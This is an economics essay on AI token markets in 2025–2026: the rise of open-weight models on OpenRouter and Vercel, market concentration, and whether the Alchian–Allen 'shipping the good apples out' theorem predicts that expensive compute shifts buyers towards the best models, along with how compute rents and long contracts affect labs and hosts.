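OpenRouter's customers responded to falling prices by buying better models. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but customers paid roughly the same average price per token throughout 2025. The score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

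In 2026 this changed, and buyers took much of the saving as lower average prices. The average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in the week of 9 November for agents, and from $0.82 to $0.41 for human users. Some of the agents' saving comes from cached tokens, which cost about an eighth as much as fresh prompt tokens and which the 2025 price averages left out. But the price for human users also fell by half, so caching by agents can't be the whole explanation. Buyers may also have kept moving to more capable models, because the cheap open models of 2026 were much better than those of 2025.

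### Small models

Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open models (under 15 billion parameters) lost share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter over the year to November 2025, even though developers kept releasing new ones. Their share should have risen if cheap AI spread use over many small models. Both medium models (15 to 70 billion) and large models (70 billion or more) gained share. Medium models had barely any use until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024.

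A low price was not enough to attract heavy use. Qwen 2 7B cost about 5 cents per million tokens, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about 15 cents, got almost 6,000 times as much use.

These size classes are based on total parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3 235B A22B counts as large although only 22 billion of its parameters are active. Part of the shift from small to large models may therefore be toward large models that are still cheap to run.

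The study found that use of open models became less concentrated. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model tokens, but by late 2025 no single model had more than 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the use.

In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai, an AI software company founded by Mozilla, objected to the finding about small models. Small models can run on a laptop or a gaming computer with free software such as Ollama or LM Studio, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use. Mozilla.ai has a commercial reason to make this point, since it offers a tool for tracking such use. But Aubakirova and colleagues had already acknowledged that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, and that total use of them may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

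Nobody in this exchange offers a count of local use, but a hypothetical case gives a sense of scale. Suppose a million people each have a laptop that generates 30 tokens a second for an hour a day. Together they would produce about 0.76 trillion tokens a week, or 0.3% of the 250 trillion that passed through OpenRouter in the last full week of November 2026. Local use could thus involve very many people and still account for a very small share of tokens. This comparison somewhat understates local use, because most of OpenRouter's tokens are text that agents send back to a model to reread, while the laptop figure counts only newly written text.

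### The rise of open models in 2026

Open models' share of tokens rose so fast in 2026 that any figure needs a date. Among the ten largest developers on OpenRouter, closed models led by about 60% to 40% in March, but open models led by about the same margin by mid-June, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a compilation of the platform's daily figures. Tunguz (2026) gives a higher open share, 69.1%, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post dated 2 June.

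The two figures count tokens differently. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used one week of data and counted only tokens from named models that could be classified as open or closed. The compilation classifies whole companies as open or proprietary, so it presumably counts the open models of a mostly closed developer such as OpenAI as proprietary. By both measures, open models made up more than half of the platform's tokens by June.

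Vercel's customers followed a few months later. The table combines OpenRouter's figures with those in Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for June, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* for July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) for August.

| Period | Gateway | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
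|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | – |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | – |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | just over 25% |

The token column is misleading without the spending column. In June, open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens but less than 4% of spending, so a token from an open model cost about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. The ratio on OpenRouter in November was about the same. These figures are simple averages of what customers paid, with no adjustment for quality, so it is partly a coincidence that they are close to the 87% discount Demirer and colleagues estimated.

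Businesses still spent most of their money on one developer. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic had 32% of Vercel's tokens in June but 61% of spending. Its share alone adds about 1,000 points to a concentration index based on tokens and about 3,700 to one based on spending. Anthropic also accounted for over 60% of spending on programming on OpenRouter for most of 2025, although its share dipped below that in November, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

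The shift to open models also reduced what intermediaries earned per token. Asplund of the research firm Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell about 60% between March and July, as Chinese open models grew from a small fraction to more than half of its traffic.

### One cheap model with two-fifths of the tokens

The rise of open-weight models made use on OpenRouter more concentrated. In the week of 1 December 2025, xAI's closed Grok 4.1 Fast, the most popular model, had 652 billion of the platform's 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was far ahead of all others, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. That was 28% less than the week before, when it must have had about 108 trillion, or roughly 43% of the platform's late-November total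 of 250 trillion a week.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the concentration index. If the largest model has a 12% share, the index can't be higher than about 1,200, whatever the other shares are. The same kind of estimate for late November 2026, using all ten models in the ranking, gives about 2,000. The weeks in the two sources may not match exactly, but a mismatch of a day or two wouldn't account for a gap that large.

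By 22 November, DeepSeek's models had held first and second place on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, V4 Flash, an earlier model in the same line, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens in July, 70% more than the next model. DeepSeek's share there had been less than 1% in April.

Token prices fell steeply in 2026, yet customers of the largest open marketplace moved towards one model. This doesn't fit well with the claim that cheap AI spreads use over many models. The claim that expensive compute concentrates use fits little better. Chip rents rose over the same year and use became more concentrated, but the model that gained was a cheap one well below the frontier. The leading models were also general-purpose ones from companies that train their own, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent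 and Anthropic, and no specialised model tuned by another company made the top ten.

### A widely spaced index with no usage data behind it

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34%. These estimates would be among the best evidence available if they were reliable, because they cover three years and the whole market.

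But Du never explains where the shares come from. The paper's data consist of prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, records of how developers trained 3,237 models, and 62 historical prices, none of which measure usage. Du acknowledges in the limitations that market shares had to be estimated from a proxy because transaction volumes weren't available, but doesn't identify the proxy. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's 34% is a share of tokens, revenue or something else. The figure is unlikely to be based on OpenRouter's token counts, since OpenAI never led there in 2025.

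Du's label for the result is also doubtful. The paper calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated" because it is below 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market that US competition authorities used until 2023. Their 2023 merger guidelines lowered it to 1,800, which 2,086 exceeds. Concentration probably did fall after early 2023, when OpenAI had few serious rivals, but these figures can't show by how much.

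### What the data leave out

The gateways handle a small part of the market. If Asplund's estimate of $140 million a year is OpenRouter's income from fees of about 5.5%, OpenRouter's customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year on models in July 2026. In an interview transcribed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* (2026), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that the world outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June. OpenRouter would then account for about 2% of that spending. The Atlanta Fed (2026) used a survey of firms to put expected AI investment by US companies in 2026 at about $280 billion, but that includes much more than access to models.

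The sample consists of customers who chose a service that makes switching models easy, so it probably exaggerates how readily the average business switches. A random 2% sample wouldn't have this bias. The data leave out people who pay for ChatGPT subscriptions and businesses such as a bank with a two-year contract for one developer's models through its cloud provider. Including them would almost certainly raise the large closed developers' share. Tunguz, who reported the 69.1% figure, says in the same post that open models are still a fraction of overall AI use.

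Other gaps could push the result the other way. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own or rented chips doesn't report its token counts to anyone. Use on phones and laptops, where small models are most common, also goes unreported. Developers' internal use, such as by Google's search engine or Anthropic's engineers, is also missing from the counts, and it goes mostly to their own models. Nobody knows how large any of these omissions are, so we can't assume they cancel out.

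The largest gap in the evidence on whether cheap compute leads to customised AI is data on the use of fine-tuned models. A firm that tunes a model for its own work usually has no reason to list it on a marketplace. The few derived models that are listed have modest shares. Aubakirova and colleagues report that TNG, a German consultancy that builds models by combining the parameters of several DeepSeek models, had 1.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with 14.4 trillion for DeepSeek itself. Cursor's Composer 2 is probably among the most heavily used tuned models, but its tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's rankings. Counts of derived models on download sites can't fill this gap, because people may download a model without using it.

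## The argument that expensive compute pushes buyers towards the best models

The claim that expensive compute concentrates use on the best models rests on the Alchian–Allen theorem, which the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen published in their 1964 textbook *University Economics*. According to the theorem, when a fixed charge raises the prices of two similar goods by the same amount, people buy a higher proportion of the better one. In the AI version, the goods are a better and a worse model, and the charge is the cost of compute.

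### Grapes, apples and a shipping charge

Alchian and Allen's example was about grapes, and the blog Conversable Economist (2013) gives the original numbers. Good grapes cost 10 cents a pound where they grow, poor ones cost 5 cents, and shipping either kind costs 5 cents a pound. Near the vineyard, someone who buys a pound of good grapes gives up two pounds of poor ones. In a distant city, the prices are 15 and 10 cents, so the buyer gives up only a pound and a half. Good grapes are more expensive there but cheaper relative to poor ones, so people in the city should buy a higher proportion of them. They may still buy fewer good grapes in total, because both prices are higher.

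Economists often call this "shipping the good apples out". In 1975 a reader of the *Seattle Times* complained that Washington State's best apples never seemed to reach local shops, and an economist wrote in, applying the grape argument to apples. He later co-wrote *Shipping the Good Apples Out* (Borcherding and Silberberg, 1978), which works out when the argument is valid.

They were replying to John Gould and Joel Segall, who had objected in the late 1960s that the theorem doesn't follow from the law of demand. That law covers a change in one relative price, but a shipping charge changes two, because it raises the prices of both good and poor apples relative to everything else a person might buy. Some people will respond by buying fewer apples overall, and they might mostly be people who used to buy good ones.

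Borcherding and Silberberg accepted the point and derived a formula that includes it. Let good 1 be the better product, good 2 the standard one and good 3 everything else, with quantities x and prices p. For each small increase in the charge, the ratio of good 1 to good 2 changes by

(x₁/x₂) × [(ε₁₁ − ε₂₁)(1/p₁ − 1/p₂) + (ε₂₃ − ε₁₃)/p₂]

Each ε is an elasticity. For example, ε₂₁ is the percentage change in purchases of good 2 when the price of good 1 rises by 1%. The first product inside the square brackets represents switching between the two goods, and it is positive whenever they are substitutes and good 1 costs more. The last term depends on which of the two competes more closely with everything else. If it is negative and large enough, it reverses the theorem's conclusion.

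An AI example shows how. Suppose the alternative to both models is to have an employee do the work, and the better model, which costs twice as much, is the only one that can really replace the employee. A small charge raises its price by 1% and the cheap model's price by 2%. Suppose these changes have the following effects on use:

- Use of the better model falls by 2% because of its own price and rises by 0.8% because the cheap model costs more, a net fall of 1.2%.
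- Use of the cheap model falls by 1% because of its own price and rises by 0.4% because the better model costs more, a net fall of 0.6%.

The better model has become relatively cheaper, but its share of use has fallen, because some of its work has gone back to employees.

Borcherding and Silberberg thought this kind of reversal was unlikely in practice. When two goods are close substitutes, buyers switch between them so readily that the first product is much larger than the last term. Golden Delicious and McIntosh apples also probably compete with other goods in much the same way. AI models are close substitutes for some jobs, such as summarising a short email, but not for a week of programming that only the best models can finish. The theorem is therefore most reliable for jobs that either model could do.

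The theorem also assumes that real income stays constant. A charge changes relative prices, but it also makes buyers poorer, and poorer buyers may choose cheaper goods. Borcherding and Silberberg conceded that this income effect, if strong enough, can overturn the theorem's prediction, along with almost any other prediction in economics.

The charge also has to fall on each unit. Cowen and Tabarrok (1995), in *Good Grapes and Bad Lobsters*, argued that earlier work had carelessly treated entry fees as unit charges. A tourist who has paid the airfare to Maine still buys good and bad lobsters at local prices, so the fare doesn't change their relative price. In AI, the equivalents of the airfare are the cost of setting up a system and the rent on a cluster that a firm has already leased for two years. Neither depends on which model the firm uses for its next job, so neither should affect that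 choice.

### Evidence from trade

Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out?*, tested the theorem on more than 5,000 categories of goods imported by the United States and five South American countries in 1994. They couldn't observe quality directly, so they used the average price before shipping costs as a proxy. If an exporter's motorcycles sold for more in one country than in another, before freight, Hummels and Skiba inferred that the exporter had sent better motorcycles to the first country.

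When freight cost 10% more, the average price was about 8% to 14% higher. The effect appeared in every broad group of goods and was strongest where prices varied most, as the theorem predicts. Hummels and Skiba also considered whether exporters were charging some countries more for the same product. That would explain even the smallest estimate only if the price were 34 times the cost of production, which is hard to believe.

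Their theory matters more for AI. Suppose the freight on a good is proportional to its price raised to the power β. If β is 0, every good pays the same freight, as in the grape example. If β is 1, freight is a fixed percentage of the price, so it leaves the price ratio unchanged and the Alchian–Allen effect disappears. If β is above 1, the effect reverses. Hummels and Skiba estimated β at about 0.6, so a good with twice the price costs only about 50% more to ship.

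Unlike higher freight costs, higher tariffs went with cheaper goods, because tariffs are a percentage of the price. In the grape example, a 100% tariff on the grapes but not on the shipping would raise the city prices from 15 and 10 cents to 25 and 15. The price ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.67, making good grapes relatively more expensive again. Whether expensive compute favours the best models therefore depends on whether it works more like freight or like a tariff.

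### The argument applied to AI

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, put the theorem to his guest, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Dwarkesh Patel's example was a $2 apple and a $1 apple that become $3 and $2 after a flat $1 tariff (the tariffs that Hummels and Skiba studied were not flat). He suggested that more expensive GPUs would likewise make people willing to pay higher margins for slightly better models, because they would reason, "I'm going to be paying all this money for the compute anyway".

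Dylan Patel agreed and gave an example. An hour on an H100 might produce a million tokens of Opus, a strong Anthropic model, or two million of the cheaper Sonnet. He said that if the rent for that hour rises from $2 to $3, the price difference between the two models shrinks. He added that "all of the volumes are on the best models today".

The argument has two premises:

1. When chip rents rise, the price of every model rises by the same dollar amount.
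2. Buyers compare models by the ratio of their prices, so a lower ratio leads more of them to choose the better model.

If both are true, expensive compute shifts use towards the best models. Neither is true in general.

### Compute is rarely a fixed charge

Dylan Patel's own numbers contradict the first premise. When a chip rents for $2 an hour, a million Opus tokens cost $2 of compute and a million Sonnet tokens cost $1. At $3 an hour, they cost $3 and $1.50. The Opus tokens are still twice as expensive, and the gap has grown from $1 to $1.50. Opus uses twice as much chip time per token, so its cost per token rises by twice as much.

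Buyers also pay for more than compute, and those other costs can rescue the argument. Write the price of a model as

p = c·k + m

where c is the rent per chip-hour, k is the number of chip-hours that a unit of use requires, and m is a fixed dollar markup. Let 1 stand for the better model and 2 for the cheaper one. When the rent rises by a dollar, their prices rise by k₁ and k₂. The price ratio falls if the better model's price rises by a smaller percentage:

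k₁/p₁ < k₂/p₂

Replacing each price with c·k + m and multiplying out gives

k₁(c·k₂ + m₂) < k₂(c·k₁ + m₁)

The term c·k₁·k₂ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

m₁/k₁ > m₂/k₂

The price ratio therefore falls only if the better model has a higher markup per chip-hour than the cheaper one. Equivalently, the ratio of the better model's price to the cheaper model's must exceed the same ratio for compute. This corresponds to a β below 1 in Hummels and Skiba's analysis.

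Suppose a unit of work costs $15 on the better model, of which $3 is compute, and $1 on the cheaper one, of which 90 cents is compute. The markup per dollar of compute is $4 on the better model and about 11 cents on the cheaper one. A 50% rise in compute rents adds $1.50 to the better model's price and 45 cents to the cheaper one's, bringing them to $16.50 and $1.45. The ratio of the prices falls from 15 to 11.4, as Dwarkesh Patel's argument requires, but the gap between them widens from $14 to $15.05.

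With different costs, the ratio can rise instead. If the better model's $15 price includes $5 of compute, and the cheaper model is so small that its $1 price includes only 10 cents of compute, a 50% rise in rents raises the prices to $17.50 and $1.05. The ratio goes from 15 to 16.7, so the better model becomes relatively more expensive.

If sellers set markups as percentages, the ratio doesn't change. In the original example, a 50% rise in compute costs would then raise the prices to $22.50 and $1.50. Standard theory predicts that a seller with market power will use a percentage markup if each 1% rise in price always loses it the same percentage of sales. The outcome therefore depends on how sellers set prices when their costs change.

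A firm that rents chips and runs open-weight models without a licence fee pays no markup on either model. The ratio between its costs for the two models is the ratio of the chip-hours they use, which doesn't change with rents. The gap in dollars grows as rents rise, though, so the firm has more reason to pick the model that needs less compute.

The best models probably earned more markup per chip-hour in 2026, at least compared with open models from competing hosts. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an investor's article that cites SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. If compute is the only cost, markup rose from 61 cents to $2.33 per dollar of compute. Hosts of open models compete with one another to sell the same product and presumably earn much less. But the 70% is an average across Anthropic's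 models, and there is no public data on whether Opus earns more per chip-hour than Sonnet, which is the Patels' own example.

### Staff time and the cost of a finished job

The calculations so far include only the price of the model. Adding the cost of staff time to get the cost per completed task can reverse the result.

If each job takes $20 of staff time with either model, the totals are $35 and $21. After the 50% rise in rents, they are $36.50 and $21.45, so the ratio rises slightly, from 1.67 to 1.70. Staff time counts as part of m in the formula because rents don't affect it. The cheaper model uses so little chip time that adding $20 to both markups makes its non-compute cost per chip-hour much larger than the better model's. With staff time included, expensive compute makes the better model a slightly worse deal, even though the ratio of token prices has fallen.

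Staff time fits the theorem much better than compute does. It adds $20 to each job whichever model the employee uses, and reduces the ratio from 15 to 1.67. Borcherding and Silberberg argue that restaurants buy most of the top-grade beef because the cost of cooks, waiters and decor makes the extra cost of a better steak relatively small. Similarly, a law firm may buy the best model, whatever chips cost, because it pays someone hundreds of dollars an hour to read the model's output.

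The amount of compute per job is also uncertain. A better model that needs fewer attempts could have a lower k, but its reasoning tokens may raise k again. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models and found that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by roughly half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

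### Buyers who compare gaps

The second premise, that buyers respond to price ratios, would fail for some buyers even if compute were a fixed charge. Econlib, an economics website, illustrates the theorem with a couple who choose between a $400 hotel and a $100 one. If they also have to pay $200 for a babysitter, the totals are $600 and $300, so choosing the better hotel costs twice as much instead of four times as much. A commenter objected that the better hotel costs $300 extra with or without the babysitter. On this view, a couple who upgrade because of the babysitter have confused themselves by adding an irrelevant cost to both options.

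The reader is right about a couple who will take exactly one trip. A standard model of such choices comes from Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*. Each person buys one unit or none. A buyer with a taste for quality θ values a product of quality q at θ × q dollars and buys whatever leaves the largest surplus over the price. Someone chooses the better of two products if

θ × (q₁ − q₂) > p₁ − p₂

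Only the gap in prices matters here, and the ratio plays no part.

Suppose buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 30. The cheaper AI model has quality 1 and costs $1, and the better one has quality 2 and costs $15. Buyers with θ above 14 choose the better model, those between 1 and 14 choose the cheaper one, and those below 1 use no AI. The better model therefore gets 16 of every 29 purchases, or 55%. The table shows how different price increases change its share.

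| Change | Prices | Ratio | Gap | Better model's share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.00 and $1.00 | 15.0 | $14.00 | 55% |
| Rents up 50%, fixed dollar markups | $16.50 and $1.45 | 11.4 | $15.05 | 52% |
| Rents up 50%, percentage markups | $22.50 and $1.50 | 15.0 | $21.00 | 32% |
| Flat $1 charge on both | $16.00 and $2.00 | 8.0 | $14.00 | 57% |

With fixed dollar markups, the ratio falls by about a quarter, but the better model still loses share because the price gap has grown by $1.05. Percentage markups widen the gap much more and cut the better model's share to 32%. Only the flat charge has the effect that Dwarkesh Patel described, and even then nobody switches to the better model. Its share rises because buyers with tastes between 1 and 2, who had all been using the cheaper model, stop using AI.

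Other buyers respond to the price ratio because they can trade quantity for quality. A marketing team might buy one slogan from the best model, or pay the same amount for fifteen from the cheap model and keep the best of them. If the ratio falls to 11.4, the team can get only about eleven cheap slogans for the price of one good one, so the best model looks like a better deal. If each 1% fall in the ratio raises these buyers' use of the best model relative to the cheap one by 2%, the fall from 15 to 11.4 raises it by about 74%. The same price changes that reduce the best model's share among one-job buyers would therefore increase it sharply in this group.

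The result therefore depends on the mix of buyers, which nobody has measured. A single difficult job, such as finding one security flaw, may be beyond a cheap model however many times it tries. Bulk work such as sorting support tickets has a fixed volume, so the buyer has no reason to sort the same tickets fifteen times just because the model is cheap. In both cases the buyer should compare gaps. More attempts can make up for a cheap model's lower quality only if the job benefits from repeated attempts and the buyer has an inexpensive way to pick the best result, such as automatic tests that software can run on each attempt.

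Sellers' decisions can further weaken the link between relative prices and purchases. *Shipping the good apples under strategic competition* (Creane, 2019) models exporters with market power who face buyers like Mussa and Rosen's, and who decide how much to produce and how many good and bad units to ship. In the model, a higher shipping charge always lowers the relative price of good units in the export market, but it can also lower their relative sales there if export buyers care sufficiently less about quality than buyers at home. The details don't carry over to AI, because Creane's exporters produce a fixed fraction of bad units by accident, which isn't how AI companies come to sell cheap models. But the model shows that relative sales of the better good need not rise when its relative price falls.

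### Budgets and the choice to use no AI

The theorem holds real income constant, but when prices rise, a department with a fixed AI budget can buy less. Suppose a firm spends its $1,600 a month on 100 hard jobs at $15 each and 100 easy ones at $1 each. After the rise in rents (with fixed dollar markups), the same jobs cost $1,795, which is $195 over budget. Cancelling all the easy jobs would save only $145. Moving a hard job to the cheap model saves $15.05, so the firm can stay within its budget by moving 13 of them. The better model's share of jobs then falls from 50% to about 44%. Tight budgets tend to have this effect because most of the money, and so most of the potential savings, is in the jobs done by the expensive model.

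Most firms spend too little on AI for a price increase to matter. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. A 50% price increase would add about $8 per employee per month, which few managers would notice. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, as much as many salaries, and the same increase would add $5,100. Those firms provide 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so budget limits may affect most of the spending even if they affect few firms.

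The heaviest users seem to watch their costs. Kharazian told Phillips in late November that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. The monthly numbers are less consistent. Spending per employee in the top 1% fell nearly 10% in August but rose 9% in October.

Buyers can also stop using AI for some jobs. In the table, everyone who left had been using the cheap model, which raised the better model's share. Something similar could happen if firms dropped bulk work worth only a few cents a job, such as tagging old photographs. But exit could also reduce the best models' share, as in the earlier example where employees took back work from a model that could replace them. If a model that can do a programmer's job becomes too expensive, its buyers can hire a programmer instead. Firms would not tag a million photographs by hand if the price of AI rose; they would leave them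 untagged. Which kind of exit dominates therefore depends on how many of these bulk jobs are worth barely more than they cost.

### When the argument holds

Dwarkesh Patel's argument is strongest for two models that need about the same compute per job. Suppose both need $2 of compute, but the better one sells for $10 and the other for $3. A 50% rise in rents adds $1 to each price, which lowers the price ratio from 3.3 to 2.75 and leaves the gap at $7. Buyers who compare ratios then move towards the better model, while those who compare gaps have no reason to move away from it. This is a true Alchian–Allen case, and it fits his phrase "slightly better models". A closed model and an open one of similar size could be such a pair if the closed model's developer charges much more for a small advantage.

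The argument is even stronger when the better model needs less compute for the whole job, because higher rents then reduce both the ratio and the gap. When the better model needs much more compute, as in Dylan Patel's example, higher rents widen the gap and give many buyers a reason to switch to the cheaper model. In all these cases, the higher rent affects buyers' choices only if sellers pass it on, which they may not do when they hold long contracts or are competing for market share.

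Token usage in 2026 gives the argument little support. Tunguz analyzed OpenRouter's data from August and found that 84% of tokens went to models below the state of the art. Six models accounted for 80% of the volume. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance. Dylan Patel's remark is more accurate about revenue, since most of the spending went to closed models.

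A price difference that large also limits how far higher rents can push buyers towards the best models. Suppose compute makes up 30% of Fable 5's $20 and 90% of the cheap models' $0.50, which favours the argument. If rents rose by 57%, as the B200's did in the year to late November, and sellers passed on exactly the extra cost, the prices would be about $23.40 and $0.76. Fable 5 would then cost 31 times as much as the cheap models instead of 40 times. Few buyers who had rejected it at the old prices would be likely to switch.

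Usage among business customers followed a similar pattern. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of usage among Ramp's customers fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, notes that 45% was still higher than at the start of July, so the decline may have been a short-term fluctuation. But he also heard from companies that were setting cheaper models as the default for all their staff. Their employees mostly moved to mid-priced closed models, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Only 3.6% of the businesses used services that give access to open models.

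These shifts don't refute the theorem, because customers never faced a higher price even though chip rents were rising. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. This fall doesn't test the theorem in reverse either, because it wasn't uniform across models. Tunguz points out that Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, whereas OpenAI cut the price of its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July. That cut made any model whose price stayed the same five times as expensive relative to Luna, while the 50% rise in rents in the worked example changed the price ratio by only about a quarter.

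## How scarce compute changes what suppliers offer and to whom

During a compute shortage, many buyers can't get every model they are willing to pay for, although the good-apples argument assumes they can. Chip owners decide which AI companies to rent to, and those companies decide which customers to serve and with which models. These decisions can concentrate or disperse AI use even if buyers' tastes don't change.

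### Bidding for chips by the megawatt

Analysts often compare large data-centre deals by electrical power, which limits how many chips a site can run. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That is about 730 chips per megawatt.

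In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, analyst Dylan Patel estimated that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. He put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. Outsiders can't easily check his estimates.

If they are right, Anthropic can outbid almost anyone. If the rent rises to $25 million per megawatt, a company that earns $50 million per megawatt keeps half, while one that earns $20 million loses $5 million and will probably give up its chips. SpaceX already charges rents like this. Patel put its deals with Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Digital Citizen's *SpaceX signs massive Google compute deal* reports that Google's lease costs $920 million a month for the equivalent of about 110,000 Nvidia chips, which works out to about $11.50 per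 chip-hour.

Most chip owners can't charge that much because they have to agree the rent before they build. A typical cloud company needs a customer's signed commitment before lenders will finance the data centre, and at that stage the customer can still go elsewhere. SpaceX and Meta paid for their chips without waiting for customers, so they can sell finished capacity to labs that need it immediately. Patel expected most compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

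Average revenue per megawatt also overstates what a lab would pay for its next megawatt. Suppose a lab serves customers with 1,000 megawatts and earns $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. Another 500 megawatts might raise its revenue to only $60 billion, because it would have to cut prices or take on less valuable jobs to keep the new chips busy. The added capacity would bring in $20 million per megawatt, so the lab shouldn't pay $25 million per megawatt for it. In a severe shortage, the revenue from each added megawatt is closer to the average, because the lab is already turning away customers who would pay full price.

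Patel's figure of $50 million in revenue per megawatt seems to count only the capacity that serves customers, which he put at about 40% of a lab's compute. Averaged over all of the lab's compute, revenue would be $20 million per megawatt. A lab could therefore pay $40 million per megawatt for a few sites, but paying that much for all its compute would cost twice its revenue.

### The rent at which open-model hosts lose money

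At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, Patel said, anyone can make money by renting a rack of new Nvidia chips, downloading Kimi and selling its output on OpenRouter. He didn't say how much such a host earns, so any break-even rent has to be an illustration:

break-even rent = revenue per megawatt × (1 − share of revenue spent on royalties and other costs)

Suppose a host earns $20 million per megawatt and spends 10% of it on staff and fees. It breaks even at a rent of $18 million. If it also owes the developer 30% of revenue, the most Moonshot was asking of the big clouds for K3, it breaks even at $12 million, which is within Patel's range for ordinary rents. The table shows what is left per megawatt at different rents, assuming the lab also spends 10% of revenue on other costs.

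| Annual rent | Lab earning $50m | Host earning $20m | Same host with a 30% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | $33m | $6m | $0 |
| $18m | $27m | $0 | –$6m |
| $25m | $20m | –$7m | –$13m |
| $40m | $5m | –$22m | –$28m |

The table holds token prices fixed, but they would probably rise if all hosts faced the same increase in rent. At a rent of $25 million, the host without a royalty would need about 39% more revenue per megawatt. If its chips stayed as busy as before, it would have to raise a price of 50 cents per million tokens to about 70 cents, still a small fraction of Fable 5's price. Many customers would pay that, so higher rents needn't drive open models off the market.

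A host that must rent at the new rate while its competitors still pay the old one is worse off, because it can't raise its prices alone. Some hosts can't find enough chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that used to lease all their capacity from clouds but have started buying hardware because leasing has become harder.

### Long contracts

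Long contracts save the large labs a great deal when the market rises, because the labs keep paying the old rents. According to Patel, Anthropic still paid about $13 million per megawatt for much of its compute in August. If a newcomer had to pay $25 million, it would spend $12 billion a year more than Anthropic on a thousand megawatts. Parekh reports that by September, long-term compute commitments had reached $517 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI.

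Smaller firms struggle to get such contracts. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A start-up that may not exist in three years can't safely sign, even if it can afford this month's rent. The large labs are also starting to compete for smaller sites. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, describes both companies looking for 20-to-30-megawatt facilities because their giant projects are running late. At Colossus 1's density, a site of that size holds about 15,000 to 22,000 chips, which a mid-sized host might otherwise have rented.

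Either party can end some long contracts early. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. The Next Web reports that Google's lease has a similar clause that applies after 31 December 2026. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back if another customer offered more, and the labs could leave if rents fell.

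A firm that can't leave its rental contract has to keep paying for chips it no longer needs. In *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, Faisal (2026) cites brokers who describe a well-known start-up that earns tens of millions of dollars a month and has begun to resell spare capacity. Such developers rented enough chips for their training runs, and the servers sit idle between runs.

### How much of the world's compute the labs hold

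Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 and would be taking half of all new compute by the end of 2027. His 2026 estimate may be a little high. The two labs began 2026 with about 3.3 gigawatts between them, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Patel expected each to end the year with more than 5. If each reached 5.5, they would have added 7.7 gigawatts, about a quarter of the 30 he expected to be added worldwide.

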